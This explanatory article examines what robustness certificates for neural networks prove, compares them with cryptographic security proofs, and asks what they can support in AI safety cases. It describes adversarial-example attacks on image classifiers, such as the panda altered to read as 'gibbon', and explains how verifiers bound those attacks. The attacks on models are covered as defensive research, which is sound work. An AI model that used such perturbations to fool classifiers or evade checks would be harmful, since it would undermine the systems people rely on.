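# What a provable robustness certificate should and should not license in an AI safety case

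## What do a robustness certificate, a security proof and a safety case each claim?

A robustness certificate is a mathematical proof that a given AI model's output stays the same for every input change in a stated set. Machine-learning researchers developed certificates in response to adversarial examples, which are altered inputs that make a model err. Cryptographers have used a comparable tool, the security proof, since the 1980s. A security proof is an argument that if anyone could break a cryptographic scheme, in a defined sense, a stated assumption would be false. Safety engineers write safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. AI companies have begun to use safety cases for their most capable models, and a certificate can be part of the evidence. Its value as evidence depends on exactly what it proves, and cryptographers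 have learned over several decades that people easily misread proofs.

### Adversarial examples

The usual illustration is a photograph of a panda. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) added a faint computed pattern to the picture and ran it through GoogLeNet, an image classifier. According to *Adversarial Examples* (2018), the network labelled the original "panda" with 57.7% confidence and the altered version "gibbon" with 99.3%. The two pictures look the same to a person. The pattern changed each number in the image by about the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) puts the change just below that step, so saving the altered picture as an ordinary PNG file would erase it.

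Goodfellow and colleagues explained the effect using a linear model, which multiplies each input number by a weight and adds the results. If each of n inputs shifts by ε in whichever direction raises the sum, and the weights have average size m, the sum rises by ε × m × n. Each input moves by only ε, but an image has many inputs. With 150,000 inputs, an average weight of 0.01 and a shift of 0.007, the sum rises by 10.5. Neural networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argue that they behave linearly enough for the same thing to happen. The problem did not go away after GoogLeNet. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) gives a theoretical result, which its title states.

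For years, researchers proposed defences and showed that they stopped the known attacks, and then somebody defeated them with a stronger or just better-tuned attack. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the common pattern of the field. A certificate is meant to break this cycle, since it also covers attacks that nobody has invented yet.

### The robustness certificate

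Write f for the model, x for an input and r for a distance. The definition that Brau and colleagues give is short:

> for every x′ within distance r of x, f(x′) = f(x).

A robustness certificate is a proof of this statement for a particular f, x and r, where r is called the certified radius. A verifier is a program that computes or checks the proof (the next section covers the methods). A verifier is sound if it never accepts a false statement. A sound verifier may still fail to certify inputs that are robust, so a missing certificate does not show that an attack exists.

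What a robustness certificate claims depends heavily on how distance is measured. An image is a list of numbers, one per pixel and colour, and *SoK* (Li, Xie and Li, 2020), a survey of the field, describes the usual measures. The maximum-change measure, ℓ∞, is the largest change to any single number. Euclidean length, ℓ2, is straight-line distance, found by squaring every change, adding the squares and taking the square root. Some work also uses ℓ1, the sum of the sizes of the changes. For an input of two numbers, the points within a fixed distance of x fill a square under ℓ∞ and a circle under ℓ2.

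The maximum change and the Euclidean length of an alteration can differ greatly when an input contains many numbers. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, each on a scale from 0 to 1. If every number shifts by one 8-bit step, 1/255, the maximum change is only 0.004, but the Euclidean length is about 1.5 because the tiny shifts accumulate. A certificate with a Euclidean radius of 0.5 does not cover this invisible alteration, although it does cover one that changes a single colour value by half its scale. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, give the general relation. For an input of d numbers, a Euclidean certificate of radius r covers maximum-change attacks only up to r/√d, which for this picture and a radius of 0.5 is about a third of one 8-bit step. A radius is therefore meaningless without its measure of distance, and even with the measure, it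 takes some work to see what the radius covers.

A threat model is a statement of what an attacker wants, knows and can do. According to Li and colleagues, most work on certificates assumes an attacker who wants a wrong label and knows everything about the model, including its parameters, but can move the input by at most r. The definition does not limit the attacker's computing power, nor does it require an attacker. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) notes that input data can also be noisy because of a poor sensor, and the same guarantee applies.

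The definition covers a single input, x. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report on the annual contest between verifiers. Their typical example of a task consists of a classifier of handwritten digits, one input image, one radius and a time limit. To get a figure for the whole model, researchers repeat this over a test set and report the certified accuracy, which is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and that have a certificate at a stated radius. If that share is 60%, the remaining 40% are a mixture of wrong answers, fragile answers and answers that the verifier could not settle. A new image has no certificate until someone computes one for it.

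A certificate also does not show that f(x) is right. Brau and colleagues state that it establishes a stable prediction, not a correct one. If the model is confidently wrong at x, the certificate guarantees that it remains wrong throughout the neighbourhood. Cullen and colleagues give the example of a classifier that assigns every input the same label, which is useless even though every input gets a certificate. They also point out that the certified radius is a lower bound on the distance to the nearest input with a different label. People often describe it as a bound on the distance to the nearest adversarial example, but x may itself be the product of an attack. If x is the altered panda image, for example, any certificate protects the label "gibbon".

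The word "proof" needs two qualifications. Li and colleagues distinguish deterministic verifiers, which never certify a fragile input as robust, from probabilistic ones, which may do so with a small probability fixed in advance, such as 0.1%. Ladner and colleagues point out that many verification algorithms implicitly assume exact real-number arithmetic, but computers run networks in finite precision, so results for cases very close to the boundary can differ in practice.

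### The security proof

Koblitz and Menezes (2019), in *Critical Perspectives on Provable Security*, break a security proof into four parts:

1. a precise description of the scheme, including the choice of parameters, the generation of keys and any checks that users must carry out;
2. a definition of the adversary: its goal, how it may interact with the scheme, and how much computing power it has;
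3. explicit assumptions, for instance that factoring large integers is hard;
4. the proof itself, which shows that an adversary who reaches the goal would make one of the assumptions false.

A digital signature scheme, for example, consists of three algorithms, for making keys, signing messages and checking signatures. The signer uses a secret key to sign a message. The signer also publishes a matching public key, which anyone can use to check the signature.

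The adversary is harder to define. *A Digital Signature Scheme Secure Against Adaptive Chosen-Message Attacks* (Goldwasser, Micali and Rivest, 1988) criticized earlier work for calling schemes "secure" without specifying against what kind of attack, and supplied the definition that cryptographers still use. It can be described as a game in which the attacker receives the public key and may then ask the signer to sign any messages, choosing each one after seeing the previous signatures. The attacker wins by producing a valid signature on a message that the signer never signed. Goldwasser and colleagues justify letting the attacker choose the messages with the example of a notary public, who has to sign more or less whatever documents people bring. The winning condition also favors the attacker, since the forged message may be gibberish. They list more damaging results, up to recovery of the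 secret key, but a scheme that prevents any forgery prevents those too.

An older signature scheme by Michael Rabin shows how much a security proof depends on what the attacker is allowed to do. In Rabin's scheme, a signature is roughly a square root of the message modulo a large number n, and anybody who can extract such roots can factor n. Forging a signature on a chosen message is therefore as hard as factoring, so long as the attacker sees only signatures on messages that somebody else picked. But if the signer will sign messages the attacker picks, the attacker can use those signatures to factor n, which reveals the secret key. The attack relies on the same link between square roots and factoring as the proof. Many people concluded that no scheme could both have a proof based on factoring and resist chosen-message attacks, until Goldwasser and colleagues built one.

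The core of a cryptographer's security proof is a reduction, a procedure that turns any successful attack into a solution to a problem believed to be hard. Bellare (1999), in *Practice-Oriented Provable-Security*, describes it as a wrapper. Suppose somebody has a program P that forges signatures. The cryptographer puts a layer of code around P, and the combined program factors large numbers. As long as nobody can factor such numbers efficiently, no efficient P exists. The cryptographer doesn't need to know how P works, so the result covers forging programs that nobody has thought of.

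Goldwasser and colleagues stated their result in the language of complexity theory, where an attack must run in "polynomial time" and succeed with more than "negligible" probability. Bellare's complaint was that practitioners need numbers, and one of his examples shows what a numerical guarantee looks like. It concerns a method called CBC MAC, by which two parties who share a key tag their messages against tampering. The method uses a block cipher, a component that scrambles blocks of l bits. An attacker who has seen q tagged messages of n blocks each can forge a new tag with probability at most

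> ε + (3q²n² + 1) / 2^l,

where ε is the chance of telling the cipher apart from a random function with comparable effort. For 128-bit blocks, messages of 16 blocks and about a trillion messages, the fraction is roughly three in a trillion. For 64-bit blocks, the size in the older cipher DES, the same formula gives a number in the tens of millions, and since no probability exceeds 1 the theorem then guarantees nothing. It is still a correct theorem.

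The tightness gap is the factor of security lost between the hard problem and the guarantee that the reduction gives. An idealized model replaces a real component with a simplified one to make a proof possible. The best known is the random oracle model, in which the cryptographer treats a hash function (a public routine that condenses data to a short string) as a perfectly random function in the proof, but uses an ordinary hash function in the product.

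Koblitz and Menezes add a fifth step to their four, which is to interpret the theorem for the people who will rely on it. The assurance those people receive should reflect exactly what the theorem states. This step involves no mathematics, and neither a reviewer nor a computer can check it by going through the proof. Koblitz and Menezes also doubt that "proof" is the right word, because lay readers take it to mean certainty. Bellare, too, finds "provable security" misleading in some ways.

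The US standards agency, NIST, takes the fifth step carefully in its current *Module-Lattice-Based Digital Signature Standard* (2024), which specifies a signature scheme called ML-DSA. NIST defines the security goal using a slightly stricter version of the same game: even an attacker who can have arbitrary messages signed should be unable to create any further valid signature, including a second one on a message already signed. NIST names the two mathematical problems on which security rests and describes one of them as a nonstandard variant. It also tells agencies that conforming to the standard does not ensure a secure implementation, and that a product with a conforming implementation does not guarantee the security of the system around it.

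### The safety case, and what "license" means

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Case* entry defines a safety case as "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence". The argument must show, convincingly and in terms its readers can follow, that a system is safe for one particular use in one particular setting. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, trace the formal use of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. More recently, they report, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have included safety cases in their AI safety frameworks, and the UK's AI Security Institute made them a research agenda in 2024.

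Many writers of safety cases divide them into claims, arguments and evidence. In the definitions of Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, a claim is a true-or-false statement about a property of some object, evidence is an artefact that establishes trustworthy facts, and an argument is the rule that bridges the two. An invented example, for a warehouse camera that reads hazard labels on parcels:

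- **Claim:** Dust on the lens will not make the classifier misread a hazard label.
- **Argument:** Dust changes no pixel value by more than 2/255, and where the classifier reads a clean label correctly and has a certificate at that radius, no such change can alter the reading.
- **Evidence:** Measurements of what dust does to the pictures; a certified accuracy of 94% at radius 2/255 on 10,000 photographs of labels.

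People are tempted to skip the argument. Feakins and colleagues find a published safety-case framework that gives evidence for the claim that an AI system poses no risk of novel cyberattack, but no argument connecting the two. In the warehouse example, the argument reveals two weak points. The case depends on the dust measurements as much as on the certificates, and it does not cover the 6% of photographs that fall outside the certified accuracy.

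A piece of evidence licenses the claims it entitles someone to make and the decisions that may rest on those claims. A certificate alone licenses the claim that a particular model gives a particular output on every input within distance r of a given input. The claim about dust also requires the measurements, and a decision to run the warehouse without human checks requires much more evidence.

*Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (2020), a collection of technical notes, introduces an "evidential threshold", the point at which the evidence for a claim is good enough for the writer of a safety case to reason from it deductively. Somebody has to judge when a claim has reached that point because, as *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) notes, evidence often does not guarantee the truth of the premise it supports. The proposed measures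 of the weight of evidence all depend only on the probability of the claim before and after the evidence. *Assurance 2.0* (2020), a manifesto for stricter safety cases, also requires evidence to discriminate between a claim and its alternatives, including its negation.

That condition is a useful test for certificates. Suppose that 99% of inputs are clean, meaning nobody has tampered with them, and that a verifier certifies 80% of clean inputs and 80% of tampered ones. A certified input then still has a 99% probability of being clean, so the certificate is valid but irrelevant to the claim that nobody has tampered with the input. In practice, the two certification rates may differ somewhat. Cullen and colleagues allow that tampered inputs may tend to have smaller certified radii, but they call this a heuristic with no theoretical backing.

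### The two kinds of proof side by side

| | Robustness certificate | Security proof |
|---|---|---|
| **Ranges over** | Every input within radius r of one input, for one model | Every way of playing a defined game against the scheme |
| **Limit on the attacker** | Size of the change, in one measure of distance; no limit on computing effort | Computing effort and number of requests; free choice of messages |
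| **Conditional on** | A sound verifier, and arithmetic that matches the proof; if probabilistic, a small accepted chance of error | The hardness of a problem such as factoring; often also an idealized model |
| **Leaves out** | Whether the output is correct; earlier tampering; larger changes and other kinds of change; inputs without a certificate | Theft of the secret key; leaks through timing or power use, unless the game includes them; faulty implementations |

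A deterministic certificate needs no hardness assumption because it proves that no input within the radius changes the output, so even an attacker with unlimited computing power could not find one that does. Forged signatures, by contrast, do exist, and an attacker with unlimited time could find one by testing one string of bits after another with the public key until one passed. The security proof shows only that, if the hardness assumption holds, finding a forgery takes more computation than the attacker can perform.

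A security proof covers far more cases than a certified accuracy figure. Goldwasser and colleagues stress that their result does not depend on the set of messages or on how likely each message is, so one theorem covers every message anyone will ever sign with the scheme. Certified accuracy depends on the test set by definition. If the warehouse starts to receive parcels with a new style of label, the 94% applies only to the old labels.

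The two guarantees also lapse in different ways. Large quantum computers would threaten signature schemes that rely on factoring being hard, and in 2016 NIST opened the search for replacements that led to ML-DSA. If such a computer is built, the 1988 theorem will still be true, but forging signatures will no longer be hard because factoring won't be. No advance in computing can undermine a deterministic certificate in this way, but the certificate applies to only one set of model parameters, so retraining the model means computing a new one.

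## How is a robustness certificate computed, and how far do the methods reach?

There are too many permitted inputs to compute a certificate by checking each one. A picture in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, contains 3,072 numbers. If each number can change by up to two 8-bit steps in either direction, there are about 10^2147 pictures to check. Some verifiers instead calculate with sets of inputs at once. Other methods build or wrap the model so that its output can change only slowly as the input changes, and derive the certificate from that limit.

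### Interval bound propagation

A neural network computes its output in layers. Each neuron adds up weighted inputs and passes the sum through a simple function, most often ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Interval bound propagation replaces every number in this calculation with an interval that is certain to contain it. A network with two inputs is enough to show how it works:

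> h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2), h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2), y = h1 + h2 − 1

Here, a positive y means "safe" and a negative y means "unsafe". At the input (1, 0), h1 and h2 both equal 1, so y is 1. Each of the two input values can change by up to 0.1.

1. The first input, x1, lies in [0.9, 1.1], and x2 lies in [−0.1, 0.1].
2. The difference x1 − x2 is smallest when x1 is smallest and x2 is largest, so it lies in [0.8, 1.2]. The sum x1 + x2 has the same range.
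3. Both ranges are positive, so ReLU leaves them alone.
4. Adding the lower ends and subtracting 1 gives 0.6, and the upper ends give 1.4, so y lies in [0.6, 1.4].

The whole interval is positive, which proves that no permitted change can turn the answer to "unsafe". With changes of up to 0.3, the same steps put h1 and h2 in [0.4, 1.6] and y in [−0.2, 2.2]. The interval for y includes negative numbers, so the method produces no certificate.

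The input is nevertheless robust. Both ReLUs stay positive throughout this neighbourhood, so x2 cancels out and y equals 2 × x1 − 1, which ranges over [0.4, 1.6]. The computed interval is too wide because h1 reaches its minimum at x2 = 0.3 and h2 at x2 = −0.3, and x2 cannot have both values. At this input, the method certifies changes below 0.25, although the answer does not flip until the changes reach 0.5. In a deep network, this excess width can build up from layer to layer.

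Linear bound propagation reduces the problem by storing formulas instead of intervals. Here it would record h1 as x1 − x2 and h2 as x1 + x2. Adding the two cancels x2 and gives the exact range. The bounds become somewhat loose again wherever the input to a ReLU could be positive or negative. If that input, z, lies between −1 and 1, a verifier can enclose ReLU(z) between the straight lines 0 and (z + 1)/2. At z = 0 the true value is 0, but the upper line allows 0.5.

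### Complete verifiers and branch and bound

Interval bound propagation is sound, because the true output always lies within the computed interval, but it is not complete. A complete verifier, given enough time, always finds either a proof or a counterexample.

Published figures for certified accuracy depend on the verifier as well as the model. In *Cascading Robustness Verification*, Maleki, Adibi and colleagues (2026) ran two incomplete verifiers on one classifier of handwritten digits. They estimated that at most 48% of the inputs were robust. The fast verifier certified 14% of the inputs. The slower one, which computes tighter bounds but often failed to finish its calculation, certified 22%. When they ran the fast one first and the slow one on the remaining inputs, the certified share rose to 36% and the running time fell from 156 minutes to 72. Developers often train a network to make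 one kind of bound tight, and Maleki and colleagues warn that such a network can score badly with a verifier that uses another kind.

Branch and bound turns an incomplete method into a complete one by splitting the problem into parts and bounding each part separately. In the small network with changes of up to 0.3, splitting x2 at zero is enough. In the half where x2 lies in [−0.3, 0], x1 − x2 lies in [0.7, 1.6] and x1 + x2 in [0.4, 1.3], so y lies in [0.1, 1.9]. The other half gives the same result by symmetry. Both intervals are positive, which proves the robustness that interval bounds could not prove without the split. If a part still had a negative lower bound, the verifier would split it again.

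Verifiers usually also look for counterexamples, because finding one ends the search. For instance, if changes of up to 0.6 are allowed, the input (0.4, 0) gives y = −0.2, so no certificate is possible.

An image has too many inputs to split them one by one, so verifiers for larger networks split on neurons. Each split creates one case where the input to a ReLU is positive and one where it is negative. In each case the ReLU is a straight line, so the slack at that neuron disappears. Fifty undecided neurons can produce 2^50 cases, more than a quadrillion. Good bounds settle most cases early, but Maleki and colleagues note that the problem is NP-hard in general (no known method solves every instance quickly) and that the worst-case computation for complete methods grows exponentially with the size of the network. Complete methods are guaranteed to reach an answer only with unlimited time, and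 in practice every verifier runs with a time limit.

### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing needs no access to the inside of the network. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) turns any classifier f into a new one, g, called the smoothed classifier. To classify a picture, g makes many copies of it, adds random noise to every pixel value in each copy, runs f on all the copies and returns the label that f outputs most often. The noise is drawn from a normal distribution whose standard deviation, σ, sets its strength.

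Write pA for the probability that f gives a noisy copy the winning label, and pB for the probability of the runner-up. The inverse-normal function, Φ⁻¹, converts a probability into a number of standard deviations: 0.5 becomes 0, 0.99 becomes 2.33 and 0.01 becomes −2.33. Cohen and colleagues proved that g returns the same label for every input within a Euclidean distance of

> r = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

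If σ is 0.5, pA is at least 0.99 and pB is at most 0.01, then r is 0.25 × (2.33 + 2.33), or about 1.16.

When an attacker moves the picture, the cloud of noisy copies moves with it and mostly overlaps the old cloud. The formula assumes the worst case for the defender, in which the 1% of copies with a wrong label all lie beyond a flat boundary, directly in the attacker's path. A boundary that cuts off 1% of the cloud is 2.33 standard deviations from the centre, which is 1.16 here, and the vote flips only when the centre reaches it. Cohen and colleagues proved that nobody can certify a larger radius from pA and pB alone. The noise is far larger than the changes it protects against, with a typical Euclidean length of about 194 for a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels and a σ of 0.5.

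Nobody can compute pA exactly for a neural network, so the verifier has to estimate it by sampling, and this caps the radius. Suppose that n noisy copies all receive the same label. That does not show that pA is 1. It shows, with 99.9% confidence, that pA is at least 0.001^(1/n), because with any smaller pA a unanimous vote would happen less than one time in a thousand. The inverse-normal function grows very slowly near 1, so extra samples buy little:

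| Noisy copies, all with the same label | Lower bound on pA | Largest radius at σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 1.91 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.9999931 | 2.17 |

Stronger noise raises the cap in proportion but also makes pictures harder to recognize. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, Cohen and colleagues found that the best σ for a radius of 0.5 was 0.25, and the smoothed classifier labelled 67% of unaltered pictures correctly. For a radius of 3, the best σ was 1.0, and it labelled 44% correctly.

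The certificate applies to the smoothed classifier g, not to the original network f. A company that certifies g may be tempted to deploy f instead because f takes much less computing time, but its product would then have no guarantee. According to *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026), certifying one picture takes thousands to tens of thousands of runs of the network, which is why most published evaluations cover at most 1,000 pictures.

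Each certificate also holds only with the chosen confidence. Hu and colleagues consider even the usual error rate, below 0.1%, unacceptable for security-critical uses. At 0.1%, a million certificates could include up to about a thousand false ones. But the error rate is easy to reduce by sampling more copies, so the objection is mostly about the extra computation. When the vote is unanimous, using three times as many copies lowers the risk from one in a thousand to one in a billion at the same radius.

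Smoothing also works only if f can recognize noisy pictures. In a comparison in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026), an older smoothing method certifies 69.8% of CIFAR-10 pictures at a radius of 0.5 in the ℓ1 measure (the sum of all changes) if the network has trained on noisy images. If it hasn't, the method certifies 10.2%, about the same as guessing. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) describes a popular alternative to retraining, which is to put a denoiser in front of an ordinary classifier. Diffusion models, the technology behind many image generators, work well as denoisers.

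The figures reported for the Laplace-bridged method are far higher than those for its predecessors. At an ℓ1 radius of 3, it reaches 81.0%, compared with 29.2% for the best earlier method in the comparison. It achieves this by tracing the noise through a locally linear approximation of the network. Unless such a method also bounds the approximation error, its certificates apply to the approximation and not to the network that people use.

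### Lipschitz certificates

A function f has a Lipschitz constant of K if moving the input by a distance d never changes the output by more than K × d. If the sign of f(x) decides between two classes, the predicted class cannot change within a radius of |f(x)|/K around x. With more than two classes, Hu and colleagues compute a radius like this against each rival class and take the smallest.

For a layered network, multiplying the constants of the layers gives a valid K. In the small network above, the first layer stretches every difference between inputs by exactly √2, ReLU never stretches differences, and the final sum stretches them by at most √2, so K is 2. Since y is 1 at the input (1, 0), the certified Euclidean radius is 0.5. This is the largest valid radius, because y reaches zero at (0.5, 0).

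The product works well here because the first layer stretches all directions equally. Usually it greatly overestimates how much the network can stretch its input. For example, if one layer doubles x1 and halves x2, and the next halves x1 and doubles x2, the pair leaves the input unchanged, but the product of their constants is 4. After ten such pairs, the product exceeds a million. Designers therefore build networks from orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect their input without stretching it, so that the product stays at 1.

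A global Lipschitz constant bounds how fast the network's output can change across all inputs, while a local one bounds it only near one input. Once the global constant is known, certifying a new picture takes one ordinary run of the network and a division. A local constant can be much smaller, which gives a larger certified radius, but Cohen and colleagues call it intractable to compute for general networks.

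Cullen and colleagues draw a related distinction between local and global certificates. A local certificate covers the neighbourhood of one input, as in the definition of a robustness certificate. A global certificate covers every pair of inputs. It guarantees that if two inputs lie within a distance ε of each other, the classifier gives both the same label or abstains on at least one of them. Abstention is necessary because a picture of a panda can be turned into a picture of a gibbon through a series of tiny steps, and a classifier that always answers must change its label at one of those steps. A globally robust classifier therefore abstains in a strip between the classes.

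This is a stronger claim than certified accuracy because it also covers untested pictures. But it does not limit how many real pictures fall into the strip, which only a test set can show. According to Cullen and colleagues, global Lipschitz methods can be ten times faster than smoothing, but they work with fewer network designs and often yield smaller radii.

### What verifiers could solve in 2026

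The annual contest VNN-COMP shows how far bound propagation with branch and bound reaches. In the main track of the 2026 edition, Ladner and colleagues ran 13 tools on 3,373 tasks in 24 sets. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 tasks (94%), with a proof in 1,982 cases and a counterexample in 1,182. It combines linear bound propagation on graphics processors with branch and bound. The same tool won in 2025, solving 2,575 tasks from 16 sets (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, 2025). Because the 2026 contest had more sets of tasks, the increase in solved tasks doesn't measure progress. Ladner and colleagues list tasks designed for year-on-year comparison among their ideas for future editions.

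The 94% says as much about the choice of tasks as about the tool. Nearly a third of the tasks concern sentence classifiers with about 4,000 parameters and 30 inputs, and α,β-CROWN solved every one. Without them its share is 91%. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry that looks for a counterexample and then computes linear bounds with no branching at all, still solved 46% of all tasks. The results for individual sets are more informative:

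| Networks | Parameters | Tasks solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, which advises aircraft on avoiding collisions | 13,000 | 186 of 186 |
| VGG-16, an image classifier for ImageNet | 138 million | 18 of 18 |
| Image classifier for TinyImageNet (200 classes) | 3.6 million | 177 of 200 |
| Image classifiers for CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 160 of 200 |
| Vision transformers for CIFAR-10 | 68,000 to 76,000 | 123 of 200 |

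In 2019 Cohen and colleagues wrote that no exact method had worked on networks with more than about 100,000 activations, the values that a network computes internally for one input. The field has since grown to include tasks on VGG-16, a network above that limit, but there are only 18 of them, and some allow only a single pixel to change.

The size of a network is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The vision transformers have about a two-thousandth of VGG-16's parameters, and the winner still failed on 77 of their tasks. Transformers, the design behind current language models, contain more complicated operations than ReLU, and the people who proposed these tasks had already cut the models down to two or three layers. They had also removed pictures that a simple method could certify or a standard attack could break, so the solved share is not a certified accuracy. (Another tool, ACT,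 reported proofs for all 200 tasks, but the proposers caution that this set may not reveal unsound verifiers, and eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer in the contest that counted as incorrect.)

The runner-up, Vibecheck, solved 3,108 tasks. Its developers wrote it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, so strong verifiers may become much easier to build. A faster program would still take exponential time in the worst case.

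### Certified accuracy in 2026

The table compares certified accuracy with clean accuracy, the share of unaltered test pictures that the same model labels correctly. The radii in the first two rows limit the largest change to any single number in the input, and those in the other rows limit the Euclidean length of the whole change.

| Test set | Radius | Model | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
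|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255, maximum change | Convolutional network, Ladner and colleagues | 83.5% | 66.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255, maximum change | Convolutional network, Ladner and colleagues | 57.2% | 35.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 36/255, Euclidean | LipNeXt, Hu and colleagues | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 108/255, Euclidean | LipNeXt, Hu and colleagues | 92.7% | 55.8% |
| ImageNet | 36/255, Euclidean | LipNeXt, Hu and colleagues | 57.0% | 41.2% |
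| ImageNet | 1, Euclidean | LipNeXt, Hu and colleagues | 41.0% | 22.4% |
| ImageNet | 1, Euclidean | Smoothed classifier, Cohen and colleagues (2019) | 57% | 37% |

Training a model to be robust lowers its accuracy on unaltered images. On CIFAR-10, training for a maximum change of 8/255 instead of 2/255 lowers this accuracy by 26 percentage points. The 2-billion-parameter LipNeXt model for a Euclidean radius of 1 mislabels more than half of unaltered ImageNet images.

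The first two rows also depend on computing time. Ladner and colleagues describe six networks trained to be certifiable, on which α,β-CROWN had 1,000 seconds for each of 10,000 test pictures. Across all six, it ran out of time on 5% of the pictures. A wider version of the network in the first row had a certified accuracy of only 60.3%, but 14.3% of its pictures were undecided, against 6.6% for the narrower one. If all the undecided pictures were robust, the wider network's robust accuracy would be 74.6%, against 72.6% for the narrower one, so it is unknown which network is more robust.

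LipNeXt is the most ambitious attempt so far to scale up deterministic certificates. Most earlier Lipschitz networks had at most 32 million parameters, and their results soon stopped improving with size, partly because keeping matrices orthogonal during training took a lot of computation. Hu and colleagues update the matrices directly within the set of orthogonal matrices. They mix information between neighbouring parts of the picture by shifting some of the values sideways, which doesn't increase distances. They trained models with 1 and 2 billion parameters for ImageNet. For a radius of 1, certified accuracy rose to 22.4%, from 14.2% for the best earlier Lipschitz network in their comparison. For a radius of 36/255, it rose only from 40.7% to 41.2%, although the earlier network had needed additional synthetic training pictures.

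The claim to have reached billion-parameter models is correct, but the gains from scale are modest. Doubling the model from 1 to 2 billion parameters added 0.9 percentage points at the smaller radius and 1.3 at the larger. In tests on 400 of the ImageNet categories, wider networks kept improving, but depth stopped helping somewhere between 64 and 128 layers. LipNeXt also leaves out attention, the central operation of a transformer, because there is no straightforward way to control its Lipschitz constant. A certified image classifier with 2 billion parameters therefore does not imply that these methods can certify a language model of the same size.

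Smoothing still leads on ImageNet at a radius of 1. The 2019 smoothed classifier certifies 37% of images, while LipNeXt, which gives a deterministic certificate, certifies 22.4%, so requiring a deterministic certificate substantially lowers certified accuracy. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* credits diffusion denoisers with the best smoothing results since 2019.

### What the radii look like

The standard radii allow only changes that people can barely see, if at all. A radius of 2/255 lets each colour value move by up to two of the 255 steps on its scale, which people cannot see in an ordinary photograph. A change of 8/255 is about 3% of the scale and might show as faint grain in a clear sky.

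Euclidean radii are harder to picture, because the attacker can concentrate the change or spread it out. According to Cohen and colleagues, a radius of 1 allows a change of 255 steps to one pixel, 80 steps to ten pixels, 25 to 100 pixels or 8 to 1,000 pixels. Spread evenly over a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, it changes each colour value by two-thirds of a step. A radius of 36/255, spread the same way, changes each value by less than a tenth of a step.

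Many harmless everyday changes are far larger. Brightening that picture by 5% of the scale raises every value by about 13 steps, a change with a Euclidean length of about 19. Painting a black square of 20 by 20 pixels on a white wall gives a length of about 35. Neither change falls within any radius in the table.

Certificates can also cover attacks that change a few pixels by any amount, which can leave visible specks. *Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of ℓ0 Attacks* (Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen, 2025) presents a verifier for these attacks. To bound a linear function, it adds up the effects of the few pixels that could do the most damage. This made the leading verifier for such attacks 1.2 to 7.1 times faster on its hardest tasks. But those tasks involve small classifiers for digits, clothing and CIFAR-10 images, and a certificate for changes to a few pixels does not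 cover a faint change to the whole image.

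## How much does a security proof promise when its bound is loose?

A verifier with loose bounds certifies less robustness than the model has. Security proofs can be loose in a similar way. Such a proof gives a reduction, which turns an attack into a solution to a hard problem, and the proof is loose if the reduction succeeds much less often than the attack or takes much longer. A loose proof is still valid, but it guarantees less security than the hard problem seems to offer. Cryptographers have argued about how much this matters since the 1990s, often using the Full Domain Hash signature scheme as the example.

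### From a forger to an RSA inverter

Full Domain Hash signs messages using the RSA function. The public key is a large number N and an exponent e, and anyone can use it to compute x^e mod N, the remainder after dividing x^e by N. Inverting RSA means recovering x from that remainder, and nobody knows a fast way to do it without the secret key. The signer hashes the message to a number below N and inverts RSA at that number to get the signature. Anyone can check the signature by raising it to the power e mod N and comparing the result with the hash.

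Bellare and Rogaway (1996), in *The Exact Security of Digital Signatures*, worked out how much security the proof for this scheme gives. The proof treats the hash function as perfectly random, so a forging program has to request every hash it uses. Suppose that a program F forges signatures. The reduction is a wrapper around F that receives a target number y and tries to invert RSA at y:

1. Let q be the total number of hashes and signatures that F requests. The wrapper picks a random position between 1 and q.
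2. When F requests the hash of a message, the wrapper picks a random number r and returns r^e mod N. F cannot distinguish this from any other random number, but the wrapper now has a valid signature for the message, namely r.
3. At the chosen position, the wrapper returns the target y instead.
4. When F requests a signature, the wrapper returns the r that belongs to the message.
5. F outputs a forged signature. If it belongs to the message at the chosen position, it is the solution to the wrapper's problem.

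F has no information about which hash is the target, so its forgery uses that hash with probability only 1/q. If F succeeds with probability ε, the wrapper succeeds with probability ε/q. Bellare and Rogaway consider a forger that sees 2^30 signatures (about a billion) and computes 2^60 hashes. Even if nobody can invert RSA with probability above 2^-61, the theorem only limits this forger's chance of success to one half.

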